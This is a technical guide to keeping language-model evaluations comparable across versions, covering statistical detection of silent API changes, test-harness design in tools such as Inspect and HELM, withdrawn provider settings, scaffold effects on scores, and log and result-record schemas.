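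The zeros may also reflect missed changes. An hourly monitor with a threshold of 0.05 would raise more than one false alarm a day, so Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule in the field. They compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24, and reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, a far larger shift than in the example above. The rule would also miss a gradual drift, because it compares neighbouring days. An auditor who wants to know whether the model still matches the audited one should keep comparing new responses with the original sample.

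Even so, the OpenAI result helps to interpret the system_fingerprint codes. One of the endpoints with no detected change between June and December 2025 was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a snapshot whose codes kept changing the following spring. Ristea and Mavroudis expect this much variation in the serving configuration to defeat methods that treat a model's outputs as a direct proxy for the model. If the codes changed as fast in 2025, most of those changes had no large, lasting effect on the first token, and a coarse alarm could run without being set off by them.

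The main weakness of log probability tracking is that many providers don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, only 164, or 23%, returned them. A provider can also make the method more expensive without meaning to. On 24 September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, so a tester could no longer ask for just one.

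### Border inputs

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that removes the need for log probabilities. It uses only the model's ordinary output on "border inputs", which are prompts for which two possible first tokens have almost exactly equal probability.

Suppose two tokens, A and B, have equal logits and no other token is likely. Each has a probability of 50% at any temperature above zero. If an update raises A's logit by 0.01, A's probability at temperature 1 becomes 50.25%, a change that would take a huge number of requests to notice. At temperature 0.001, the formula above divides the gap by 0.001 to get 10, so A's probability rises to 99.995%. The tester used to see a mixture of A and B and now sees only A. If A had started with a clearly higher logit, the tester would have seen only A both before and after the update,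 and the test would have missed it.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this. For small changes, the power of the best possible test depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, which one can write as

SNR² = Var(*δ*) / *T*²,

where *δ*ᵢ is the change in token *i*'s logit, and the variance weights each token by its probability. When two tokens are tied, the variance is (*δ*_A − *δ*_B)²/4. It stays the same as *T* falls, so the ratio grows without limit unless the update moves both logits equally. When one token leads, its probability approaches 1 so quickly that the variance shrinks faster than *T*², and the ratio falls to zero.

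In theory, two logits should almost never be exactly equal. In practice ties are common, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to the limited precision of the numbers and to the small variations between runs described above. They find and use them as follows:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that produce more than one answer.
2. Send each of five such prompts 50 times, and store the answers as the reference.
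3. At each later check, send each of the five prompts three times and compare how often each token appears.

In step 3, if the two tokens are still tied, the chance that ten draws all give A is (1/2)¹⁰, and the chance that they all give B is the same. The chance of ten identical answers is therefore 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512, so a tester who gets them has good reason to think the tie has broken.

The chance that three draws from a tied prompt all match is 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. The search in step 1 therefore misses about a quarter of true ties, but this does little harm because there are usually plenty of prompts to try. At a later check, three identical answers to one prompt would be weak evidence of a change. But if the draws are independent, all five prompts give uniform answers by chance only once in 4⁵ = 1,024 checks. Fifteen requests spread over five prompts therefore provide slightly stronger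 evidence than ten requests on one.

On a version of TinyChange with nine models, border inputs reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year with hourly checks. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, the best other method that used only output text, reached 0.88 for $67. The $2.20 covers fifteen requests an hour and the $0.14 for log probability tracking covered one, so border inputs and log probability tracking cost about the same per request.

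The researchers searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found at least one on 102 of them (78%). The method couldn't start on two endpoints because the models reasoned before answering and the API hid the reasoning, including the first token. The survey left out endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which excluded many leading models, although an earlier search had found border inputs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method also requires a low temperature, which testers can't set on later Claude models such as Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter.

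Before this survey, Chauvin and colleagues had monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026 the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Two more of the changes, at other hosts of a DeepSeek model, may reflect a swap similar to one Together AI had announced a few days earlier.

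A border input for one model is hardly more likely than any other prompt to be a border input for a different model. After a real change, the tester therefore has to search again, and the old and new measurements are not on a common scale. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids this by using the same prompts for every model. It converts the answers into numerical vectors, measures the distance between the old and new sets, and accumulates evidence over successive rounds in a way that accounts for repeated testing. Each round takes 800 short requests. In controlled tests, the method detected a new model version, a different serving program and quantization on the next round, but needed 18 rounds to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

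### Anthropic's infrastructure bugs in 2025

A provider can also change a model's behaviour by accident, and may take weeks to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse that summer.

The first bug began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. A second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third appeared when an attempt to fix a rounding problem exposed a fault in the compiler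 for one type of chip. The fault sometimes made the server discard the most likely token.

Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, and the corrected routing did not reach every platform until 18 September. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the answer right. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the symptoms differed between platforms. Anthropic has since promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

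Statistical tests that use only a few requests might not have done much better at first. If 0.8% of requests go to a faulty server at random, ten requests have only about an 8% chance of reaching it at least once. At 16%, the chance is about 83%, but one or two odd responses among ten barely move an average. These tests are good at detecting a small change that affects every request, such as new weights, but often miss a serious fault that affects only a few. To detect rare faults, a tester needs to send many more requests, preferably from several accounts and regions, and look at individual outliers as well as averages.

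### Alarms that don't matter and changes that raise no alarm

A statistically clear change may have nothing to do with the property the auditor tested. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm for a model hosted by Parasail, and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. On one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attributed to a superficial change in the tokenizer. Neither case is evidence that the model had become less safe.

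The statistical distance between endpoints is only a rough guide to how much a change matters in practice. Gao and colleagues compared these distances with the differences in the endpoints' scores on a coding test, and the distances accounted for only about 39% of the variation, so an auditor who cares about refusals has to measure them again.

When a test raises no alarm, the tester knows only that any change was too small or too rare for the test to detect, or affected something it doesn't measure. A new safety filter that blocks questions about pathogens may have no effect on the response to the letter "x". A provider could make answers shorter without altering their first token. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a provider could tune a new configuration to answer known probes as before, so they recommend keeping some probes private and changing them over time.

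The change may lie outside the system that the tester is monitoring. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for six weeks about its quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the company found three causes, all in the product built around the model, while the API and the weights were unaffected. An hourly monitor on the API could have run throughout those six weeks and correctly found no change. To detect such a change, a tester has to send probes through the same product that users have.

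## Building a test harness in layers so that a new model can be swapped in

Testers need to give each new model the same test as its predecessor, and rewriting the test program for every model could change the test. Most testers therefore use a harness, which is software that presents test items to a model, collects the outputs and scores them. Harness developers apply Parnas's principle by dividing the program into layers and trying to keep everything that depends on a particular model inside one layer.

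| Layer | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Dataset | The test items, each with an expected answer or guidance for grading |
| Task | The combination of dataset, scaffold, scorer and limits that makes up one test |
| Scaffold | The prompts, tools and control loop that turn a model into an agent |
| Model adapter | The code that translates a common request format into the one a provider accepts |
| Sandbox | An isolated environment in which the model's commands run |
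| Scorer | The rule, or the grading model, that judges the answer |
| Log | The record of the run |

Ideally, a new model requires a new adapter and nothing else.

### One test item in Inspect

Inspect is an open-source harness from Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI. One example in its guide is a capture-the-flag test, a security exercise in which the player has to find a hidden string (the flag) on a computer. Suppose one item hides the flag in an encoded text file. The item is invented, but the steps follow the guide.

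1. The dataset supplies the instruction, the correct flag and the text file.
2. Inspect starts the sandbox, here a Docker container running Linux, and copies the file into it.
3. The scaffold combines the instruction with a standing prompt and a description of two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python.
4. The scaffold passes the messages, the tools, a rule about whether the model must use a tool, and the settings to the adapter. The adapter rewrites all this in the provider's format, sends it, and converts the response back into Inspect's own format.
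5. The model responds with a shell command that decodes the file. The scaffold runs the command in the sandbox, adds the result to the conversation and calls the adapter again.
6. The loop continues until the model submits an answer. It gets three attempts, and the conversation may not exceed 30 messages.
7. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag, and Inspect writes the conversation and the score to the log.

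To test another model, the tester changes one argument on the command line, for example from openai/gpt-6-luna to anthropic/claude-sonnet-5-5. Inspect comes with adapters for more than 20 providers, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Model APIs* explains how to write one for any other. A tester can replace other layers in the same way. The institute's *Extensions* lists sandboxes, log storage and monitoring among the parts that outside packages can supply.

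A question-answering test such as SimpleQA needs no sandbox, and its scaffold is a single call to the model. But the answers are free text, so a model has to grade them. Unless the tester names a grader, Inspect uses the model under test to grade its own answers. Changing the model argument then also changes the grader, and the tester can't tell whether a higher score comes from better answers or a more lenient grader. The UK AI Security Institute's *Using Models* describes how to avoid this by assigning a fixed model to the "grader" role.

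### How other harnesses divide the work

EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, maintains the lm-evaluation-harness, which requires every model to provide three methods. One generates text until it reaches a stopping point, another returns the log probability of a given continuation, and the third returns the log probability of a whole text. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* explains that the task determines which method the harness calls. In a standard multiple-choice task, the harness computes the probability the model assigns to each possible answer instead of having the model generate text.

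This division suits open-weight models, which testers can run themselves. For hosted models, it depends on log probabilities, which providers may withhold. OpenAI's API rejects requests for log probabilities from GPT-5.5 and later models while those models are reasoning. GPT-6 Astra always reasons, so a tester who wants to give it the same questions has to let it write out an answer, which is a different measurement. Some models also include their reasoning in the written answer. Since July 2025, EleutherAI's harness has had an option to remove that reasoning before scoring, according to *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026).

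HELM, a harness from Stanford University, uses separate components to write prompts and send them. A "scenario" supplies the items, an "adapter" turns each item into a prompt, and a client for each provider sends the request. "Adapter" means something different in Inspect, so someone comparing two harnesses' settings needs to know which part the word refers to.

Harbor puts the boundary around the whole agent. According to Harbor's *Motivation*, its developers built it after releasing Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work on a command line, because they had found such tasks hard to manage at scale. Harbor's *Core concepts* defines a task as an instruction, a container environment and a test script, and an agent as any program that implements Harbor's agent interface and completes the task. AISBench's *Harbor Terminal-Bench* lists Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands among the built-in agents.

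Harbor's interface hides how the agent communicates with its model. If a provider withdraws a setting, the agent's developer handles the change, and the task stays the same. The test script can also check an outcome outside the model, such as whether a program now runs. But the tester gives up control of the prompts, the reasoning settings and the loop. Claude Code's faults in spring 2026 were in the product around the model, so a tester running it through Harbor could have recorded a decline in a model that hadn't changed. Harbor lets testers request a dataset by name and version, and they need to keep the agent's version fixed and record it just as carefully.

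### Where the adapter leaks

Facchini tried to run one fairness audit on models from five providers. The models read a start-up's pitch and a founder's profile, then decided how much to invest. Facchini sent each model the same prompts but could not use identical settings. In the baseline audit, the prompt file from September 2026 was byte-for-byte identical to the one from September 2025.

| Model | Temperature | Reasoning |
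|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.7 | Turned off |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.7 | Turned off |
| Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | 0.7 | Default; could not be turned off |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not accepted | Low effort |

An adapter can translate a setting only if the model has an equivalent. In this audit, two models answered immediately and the others could reason first, which might affect both the decision and any bias in it. The audit therefore compares Claude and GPT-5.6 only as configured. Facchini's year-on-year comparison for GPT-4.1 is more reliable because the prompts and requested settings stayed the same.

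Sometimes a tester can keep one setting only by giving up another. For example, OpenAI's API accepts a temperature for GPT-5.6 only when reasoning is off. A tester who wants to keep the temperature from an old test has to turn off reasoning, which is on by default for customers.

Reasoning effort is the clearest example of the problem because the setting looks uniform. Inspect offers seven levels, from "none" to "max", and its adapters convert them into whatever each provider accepts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning* lists the conversions.

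| Model | "low" becomes | "medium" becomes | "xhigh" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Up to 4,096 tokens | Up to 10,000 tokens | Up to 32,000 tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | low | medium | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | medium | xhigh |
| GPT-6 Astra | low | medium | xhigh |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low | medium | high |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | low, but the server runs it at high | high | max |
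| Mistral Medium 3.5 | high | high | high |

A tester who runs DeepSeek V4 Pro at low, medium and high effort gets three runs at the same effort and might conclude that reasoning makes no difference to the task. Setting effort to "none" turns reasoning off for Mistral Medium 3.5, leaves Opus 5.5 reasoning at its default effort, and produces an error on GPT-6 Astra. Leaving the setting out doesn't make effort uniform either, because the defaults range from no reasoning on Mistral Medium 3.5 to the maximum on GLM-5.3.

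Even a correctly translated effort level doesn't determine how much a model reasons. GPT-5.6 models treat the level as an upper limit, and they may not reason at all on questions that seem easy. Testers should record how many reasoning tokens each response used, where the provider reports it. They can also use the count to settle disagreements about what a setting does. For example, Facchini could not turn off reasoning on Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the UK AI Security Institute lists it as a model on which "none" disables reasoning.

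In computer-use tests, a model controls a mouse and keyboard, and the tools it uses to do so can depend on the platform. Claude Opus 5.5 accepts only a new set of computer tools on Anthropic's own API, but uses the older tool on Amazon's Bedrock platform. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers*, Inspect logs the actions in the same form either way. This makes the logs easy to compare, but the logged actions alone don't show which tools the model used.

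An adapter can also send some requests to a second model. Anthropic's safety filters decline some requests to Claude 5 models, and Inspect has an option to pass a declined request to another Claude model within the same call. This option is useful for finishing a long task, but it would distort a test of how often a model refuses unless the tester counted the fallbacks separately.

### Error, warning or silence

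When a model doesn't support a setting, the adapter's developer has to decide what happens. OpenRouter's shared request format silently ignores the temperature for Claude Opus 4.7. Inspect also drops the unsupported setting, but logs a warning. OpenRouter's format also ignored its own general effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026, when OpenRouter began passing it on. A tester who used that setting in May to compare low and high effort on one of those models was comparing two identical configurations.

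AI SDK, a programming library that works with many providers, hides less of the difference between them. AI SDK's *Provider Options* explains that developers write provider-specific settings under the provider's name, so one request can hold a section for OpenAI and another for Anthropic, and the library uses the section that matches. The code is longer, and developers have to add a section for each new provider, but a reader can see from the code that the two models had different settings.

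For a test whose results have to be comparable for years, an error is the best of these outcomes, because the tester then has to decide what to change and can record the change. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the company's API has returned a machine-readable list of each model's capabilities since March 2026, and an entry added in October shows whether the model allows reasoning to be disabled. Before a run, a harness can compare this list with the settings that the test requires and stop if they don't match. Inspect's adapters can also save the raw request and response in the log, which shows exactly what the provider received.

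### Settings that providers have withdrawn

Differences between models matter more because some providers also change their own settings. Anthropic's 2026 documentation, for example, lists several withdrawn settings that affect tests.

| Date in 2026 | Setting | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Prefilled answers | Claude Opus 4.6 does not support them |
| 16 April | Temperature and two related settings | Claude Opus 4.7 returns an error for any non-default value |
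| 22 and 28 September | Forcing the model to call a tool | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error |
| 21 October | Temperature and the same two settings | A new version of the API rejects them for every model |
| 9 November | Editing the earlier conversation | Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if the request includes reasoning from a later turn |

A prefilled answer is an opening that the tester writes and the model continues. If the opening is "The correct option is (", the next token is almost certain to be a letter, and a simple program can score it. Without the prefill, the model may begin with an explanation, so the tester has to change the test, either by writing new instructions or by using a scorer that can find the letter in a longer text.

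A new model can reject settings that earlier models accepted, even under the same API version. In *API versions*, Anthropic promises to preserve existing input and output parameters within each version, but reserves the right to add optional inputs, new output values and new variants of existing values. One version stayed current from June 2023 to October 2026 and included the temperature setting throughout. Under that version, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 rejected any temperature other than the default.

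Updating the harness can also alter a test of an old model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts a temperature setting under the older API version, but Inspect's adapter now leaves temperature out of every request to Anthropic because the new API version rejects it. If a tester ran Sonnet 4.6 at temperature zero in August and repeats the run with the current Inspect, the model will run at its default temperature, and the only sign will be a warning. Keeping the August version of Inspect avoids this, but that version may not run the newest models. The cleanest comparison is to run the old and new models again in the same version of the harness while both are available.

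The rule about edited conversations affects scaffolds most, because many of them shorten a long conversation by deleting or summarising old messages, or change the list of tools partway through. If a request sends a block of reasoning back to the API, the system prompt, tools and earlier messages must be the same as when the model produced that reasoning. Anthropic introduced this check because people also make such edits to copy a model's abilities on an industrial scale. Developers can choose to have the API remove the reasoning instead of returning an error, but the model then continues without it.

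For Claude Fable 5.1, accounts created since 31 August 2026 get the error by default, and older accounts don't. The same scaffold, run on the same model on the same day, could therefore work in one laboratory and fail in another.

### Contracts that cover behaviour

Software developers usually announce incompatible changes with semantic versioning, which uses three-part version numbers such as 2.4.1. The last part goes up for a bug fix, the middle one for a new feature that leaves existing uses intact, and the first for a change that may break them. By convention, "break" refers to the call format. Model names look similar but don't work this way. Going from Opus 5 to 5.5 turned at least three kinds of working request into errors on Anthropic's own API and lowered the default effort, even though the first number stayed the same.

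*ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) extends semantic versioning to cover behaviour in robots, which developers often assemble from modules published by different people. In one example, the new version of a grasping module takes the same input as the old one but needs a graphics processor. It also tries a different grip after a failed grasp, where the old version repeated the same grip with more force. A check of the call format would not detect either change, but the paper's contract would make this a major release.

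A contract describes a module in six respects:

- its inputs and outputs, with physical units and frames of reference
- the conditions under which it works and what it guarantees afterwards
- the hardware and computing resources it needs
- the permissions it needs
- how it fails and recovers
- its version and what it depends on

The contract states the module's requirements and side effects, which a call format leaves out, but not how the module does its job. A bug fix must not change any of the contract's six items. A minor release may reduce the module's resource needs but not increase them.

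To test the idea, Qin and colleagues reconstructed contracts from the published interfaces of real robot software and checked whether the contracts predicted failures that others had documented. They fixed their checking program before writing the contracts so they could not adjust it to the known failures. The program predicted 10 of 32 failures (31%) in one collection and 10 of 16 (63%) in another, while the best conventional check predicted at most 19% in either. The program raised no false alarms on a set of combinations known to work.

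Most of the advantage came from conflicts over resources and from renamed or removed parts of an interface. The behavioural section, which an AI tester would want most, added no measurable advantage. In the second collection it predicted three of six behavioural failures, but a conventional check that included communication settings predicted the same three. The researchers found no documented failures to test the permissions section against, and the recovery section predicted no failures. Their program also relies on developers filling in the contracts truthfully.

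A contract for a language model could still prevent some of the problems above. It could list the accepted settings, the default effort, the tokenizer and the rules for editing a conversation, and require a new major version when any of them changes. Anthropic's capability list partly covers the accepted settings. Behaviour would be much harder to cover. A robot module can guarantee that the gripper holds the object when it finishes, but no developer can guarantee that a model will refuse every request for a dangerous recipe, so the contract would have to promise a refusal rate, and someone would need a harness to measure it.

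### How much the harness moves a score

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, investigated why its public leaderboard disagreed with published results. Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with HELM and 48.8% with the version of EleutherAI's harness then in use, although the weights and questions were the same. HELM counted an answer as correct if the model's most likely next token was the right letter. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both the letter and the text. A longer answer's probability is the product of more factors, so it can score lower even if the model gives its letter the highest probability. The prompts also differed slightly. EleutherAI has since changed its version, so these scores are out of date, but the 15-point gap is larger than many differences between successive models.

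Agents add another source of variation, because the scaffold determines what the model sees, which tools it has and when it must stop. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project, runs the same models in different scaffolds. In late 2025 it published results for two Claude models on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the findings of scientific papers from their code. The two scaffolds were CORE-Agent, which was written for this benchmark, and Claude Code.

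| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, the later model | 42% | 78% |

The newer model scored 9 points below its predecessor with CORE-Agent but 36 points above it with Claude Code. The test has only 45 tasks, so the 9-point difference amounts to four tasks and could easily be chance. The 36-point difference amounts to 16 tasks, which is hard to attribute to chance. The scorer also affected the newer model's result with Claude Code, which rose to 95% after the researchers checked the answers by hand and corrected grading errors.

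Formatting failures can bias a score even when they are rare. In Facchini's audit, 251 of 248,400 responses (about 0.1%) did not follow the required one-line format. In one model's run, these failures were concentrated among founders with minority names and founders from less prestigious universities. Many testers would discard so few responses, but doing so would have distorted the result the audit was meant to measure. Facchini used a fixed rule to recover every response, and a second check by hand agreed with the rule in all cases.

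### Frozen and adapted scaffolds

A tester comparing an old model with a new one can keep the old scaffold or adapt it. The argument for keeping it is that only the model changes. The result is also useful to companies that have built a product around the old model and plan to replace the model without changing anything else.

A frozen scaffold tends to make the new model score lower than it could, though. The scaffold's developers wrote the prompts around the old model's behavior and probably fixed the failures they saw while testing it. An unchanged limit may also be tighter for the new model. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, turns the same text into more tokens than Haiku 4.5 did, so the same token limit leaves room for less work. And if a provider withdraws a setting, the tester may be unable to keep the scaffold frozen. If the scaffold edits old messages, Claude Fable 5.2 will either return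 an error or work without its earlier reasoning. In the second case, a low score is weak evidence of what the model can do.

Underestimating a model matters most when the test is meant to find dangerous abilities. A tester who reports that a model can't break into a computer network has shown only that it can't do so with the scaffold used in the test. Attackers will choose the best scaffold they can find, so a scaffold adapted to the model gives a more relevant figure.

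Adapting the scaffold to a new model changes the measuring instrument. If an engineer spends two weeks improving the prompts for the new model and nobody does the same for the old one, the difference between the scores partly reflects that work. The engineer may also tune the scaffold to the test items, which raises the score without making the agent better at anything else. And no one can know whether the best scaffold tried so far is the best possible.

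The two approaches answer different questions, so a tester should run both and report both:

1. Run both models in the old scaffold. If the new model rejects a setting, make the smallest change that works, apply it to the old model too where possible, and record it.
2. Adapt the scaffold to each model on practice items that are not in the test, with the same limits on time and money for each.
3. Run both models in each adapted scaffold.
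4. Report every score next to the exact version of its scaffold, and don't average them.

In the CORE-Bench example, a reader with all four scores can see that the comparison between the models depends on the scaffold. A reader who saw only the CORE-Agent scores would conclude that the newer model had made no progress, and one who saw only each model's best score would see a 27-point gain without learning that the scaffold had also changed.

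Testers should begin the comparison as soon as the provider announces the old model's retirement date, since they usually can't fill in missing scores once the model is retired. If full runs in every scaffold cost too much, they can choose a random subset of the items in advance and run both models on it. The scores will be less precise, but they will still show whether the scaffold changes which model does better.

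## Writing logs and result records that outlast the model

A run-time log records what a system did in use, such as each request, response and tool call, with the time of each. A result record gives a model's score on a test, along with the settings and the scoring rule. Software writes log entries automatically, often thousands a day, before anyone knows which will matter. A tester writes a result record once, for readers who will compare it with results from other models. Both may have to remain readable for years after the provider retires the model.

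### OpenTelemetry's conventions for run-time logs

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for the data that programs emit about their own operation. It traces a program's work in spans. A span records one operation, with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields, and it can contain other spans. If a user asks an agent about the weather in Paris, the log might have a span for the agent's whole run. That span would contain three others, one for the call in which the model requests a weather tool, one for the tool's execution, and one for the call in which the model writes its answer.

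OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines the fields for a model call. These are the most useful for comparing versions:

| Field | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.operation.name | Type of operation, such as "chat" | Required |
| gen_ai.provider.name | Provider, as far as the logging software can tell | Required |
| gen_ai.request.model | Exact model name in the request | Required if available |
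| gen_ai.response.model | Name of the model that answered | Recommended |
| gen_ai.request.temperature | Temperature in the request | Recommended |
| gen_ai.usage.input_tokens | All input tokens, including cached ones | Recommended |
| gen_ai.usage.output_tokens | Tokens in the response | Recommended |
| gen_ai.response.finish_reasons | Why the model stopped | Recommended |
| gen_ai.input.messages and gen_ai.output.messages | Full text, with tool calls and their results | Opt-in |
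| gen_ai.tool.definitions | Tools the model could call | Opt-in |

Logging the requested and responding models in separate fields can show that a request was redirected, but only if the provider reports the new model's name. The provider field can also be wrong. Many companies offer their models through an API that copies OpenAI's, so the logging software may record "openai" for a model that another company serves. OpenTelemetry suggests using the two model names and the server's address to work out which system answered.

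The definition of input tokens includes cached tokens, which removes one difference between providers. If a provider reports 50 cached tokens separately from 30 new ones, the logging software should add them and record 80. The total still depends on the tokenizer.

By default, the log leaves out the conversation text because it is likely to contain personal data. An investigator may therefore learn that an agent called a model at 14:02 and that the model stopped normally, but not what the agent asked it to do. The operator has to decide before an incident whether to record the text. Adding fields from the identity record, such as the effort level and a hash of the system prompt, also helps.

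The field names are still changing. Greptime (2026), a company that sells a database for such logs, lists changes to the generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name, so a search for the old name finds nothing in logs that follow the new version. Version 1.41 added reasoning tokens.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* has a rule to keep such changes from surprising users. Logging software that follows version 1.36 or earlier should keep using that version by default. To get the new format, an operator sets the environment variable OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN to gen_ai_latest_experimental. The software then writes the newest format it supports and stops writing the old one.

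This lets operators choose when to switch, but it has two drawbacks for long-term records. The old and new formats don't overlap, so an operator who wants both for a while has to arrange it separately. And because "latest" works like a model alias, an operator who opts in may get new field names with any update of the logging software. Operators should therefore pin the software's version, record the version of the conventions in every log, and keep a table that maps old names to new ones.

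OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are not yet stable. They are now in a separate repository (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the project moved them in June 2026 so that it could revise them on their own schedule. The new repository marked them as "Development" and had no official release as of 21 August.

### The Every Eval Ever schema for results

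Testers have published results in many formats, including leaderboards, research papers and the log files of different harnesses. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common schema for all of these and a public database that uses it. Each record describes one evaluation run and has up to five blocks.

| Block | What it records |
|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, whether they developed the model, and whether the result comes from a run or a document |
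| Model | The model's name and the API or local software that ran it |
| Configuration | Temperature, token limits, prompt template, tools and other settings |
| Results | Each score, its uncertainty, its possible range and whether lower is better |
| Individual items (optional) | The prompt, output, reference answer and score for each test item |

The results block has to include a definition of each score, because readers can misinterpret the number alone. A score of 0.31 is good if it measures how often a model writes toxic text and poor if it measures how often its code works.

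Few fields are required, because a stricter schema would exclude most existing results. A contributor who doesn't know the temperature omits it instead of entering a default value. Each run gets a random identifier instead of one computed from its settings, since two runs with the same listed settings may still differ in something nobody recorded. The database can therefore keep both of the conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, and the harness field shows where each came from.

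Contributors can't edit a record once the database has accepted it, because someone may already have used it in an analysis. Batzner and colleagues propose correcting an error by adding a new record and linking the old and new versions to each other. If a result turns out to be invalid, the maintainers mark it as retracted but leave it in place. Nobody had disputed a record when they wrote the paper, so they had not yet used this procedure.

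The schema can also grow without changes to old records. Each record states which version of the schema it follows and stays valid under that version. New versions can add fields, such as ones for reasoning models or agents, and a program that reads only the older fields will still work. Renaming a field, as OpenTelemetry did in version 1.37, would break that program. The project allows such changes only after a public proposal and review.

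Converters translate the logs of HELM, Inspect and EleutherAI's harness into the schema, so testers don't have to fill in the fields by hand. But if an item in a log from EleutherAI's harness has no numerical score, the converter gives it a score of zero and marks the answer wrong. A reader of the converted file can't distinguish a missing score from a wrong answer, so testers should keep the original log as well.

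### How much information the records contain

By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. In 98% of the rows, the inference platform (the service that ran the model) was missing or marked "unknown". For most of these results, nobody can tell whether the tester used the developer's own API or another host. This matters because Gao and colleagues found that hosts of the same open-weight model can produce measurably different text.

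About 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, so the 98% figure mostly reflects what papers report. When Batzner and colleagues averaged the results with equal weight for each of the 31 source formats, 27% of rows included the platform and 23% included the temperature. The schema can record this information, but most people who published results did not provide it.

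*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and adds warnings for readers. The cards show whether important settings are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether reported scores disagree. Among about 100,000 results, 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half the cases.

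To combine records, the system has to recognise different names for the same model. Reuel and colleagues give "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as an example. Matching these names is useful for finding results, but "gpt-4" is an alias and "gpt-4-0613" is a snapshot. Someone comparing versions needs the exact name the tester used, so the record should keep it alongside any standardised name.

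### What a HELM rerun revealed

Batzner and colleagues also tested whether detailed records help explain why a repeated test gives different results. They ran fourteen HELM benchmarks on the open-weight models Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B. They then converted HELM's published results and their own to the schema and compared the scores item by item. They matched items using a hash of the prompt and the first correct answer.

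The items matched in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The other three were all on the Entity-Matching benchmark, which uses pairs of product listings. Both sets had 1,000 items with the same 1,000 identifiers, but no questions in common. HELM picks the items from a table with a fixed random seed, and a newer version of pandas, a widely used data library, had put the table's rows in a different order, so the same seed selected different questions. A program that matched the items by identifier would have compared answers to unrelated questions without detecting the mismatch.

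On a reasoning benchmark, Pythia's published answers were all empty and scored zero, while the new answers contained text and some scored above zero. Files from the original HELM run showed that the model had produced text then too, but each answer began with a line break. The test settings treated the line break as a signal to stop, so HELM cut off everything after it. The original run used Together AI's servers, and the new one used a local program. The researchers could see the empty answers in the shared schema, but they needed HELM's own files to find the cause.

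On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed for each model. The test uses a temperature of 1, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability *p* of getting an item right, the chance that two independent runs give the same score is

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

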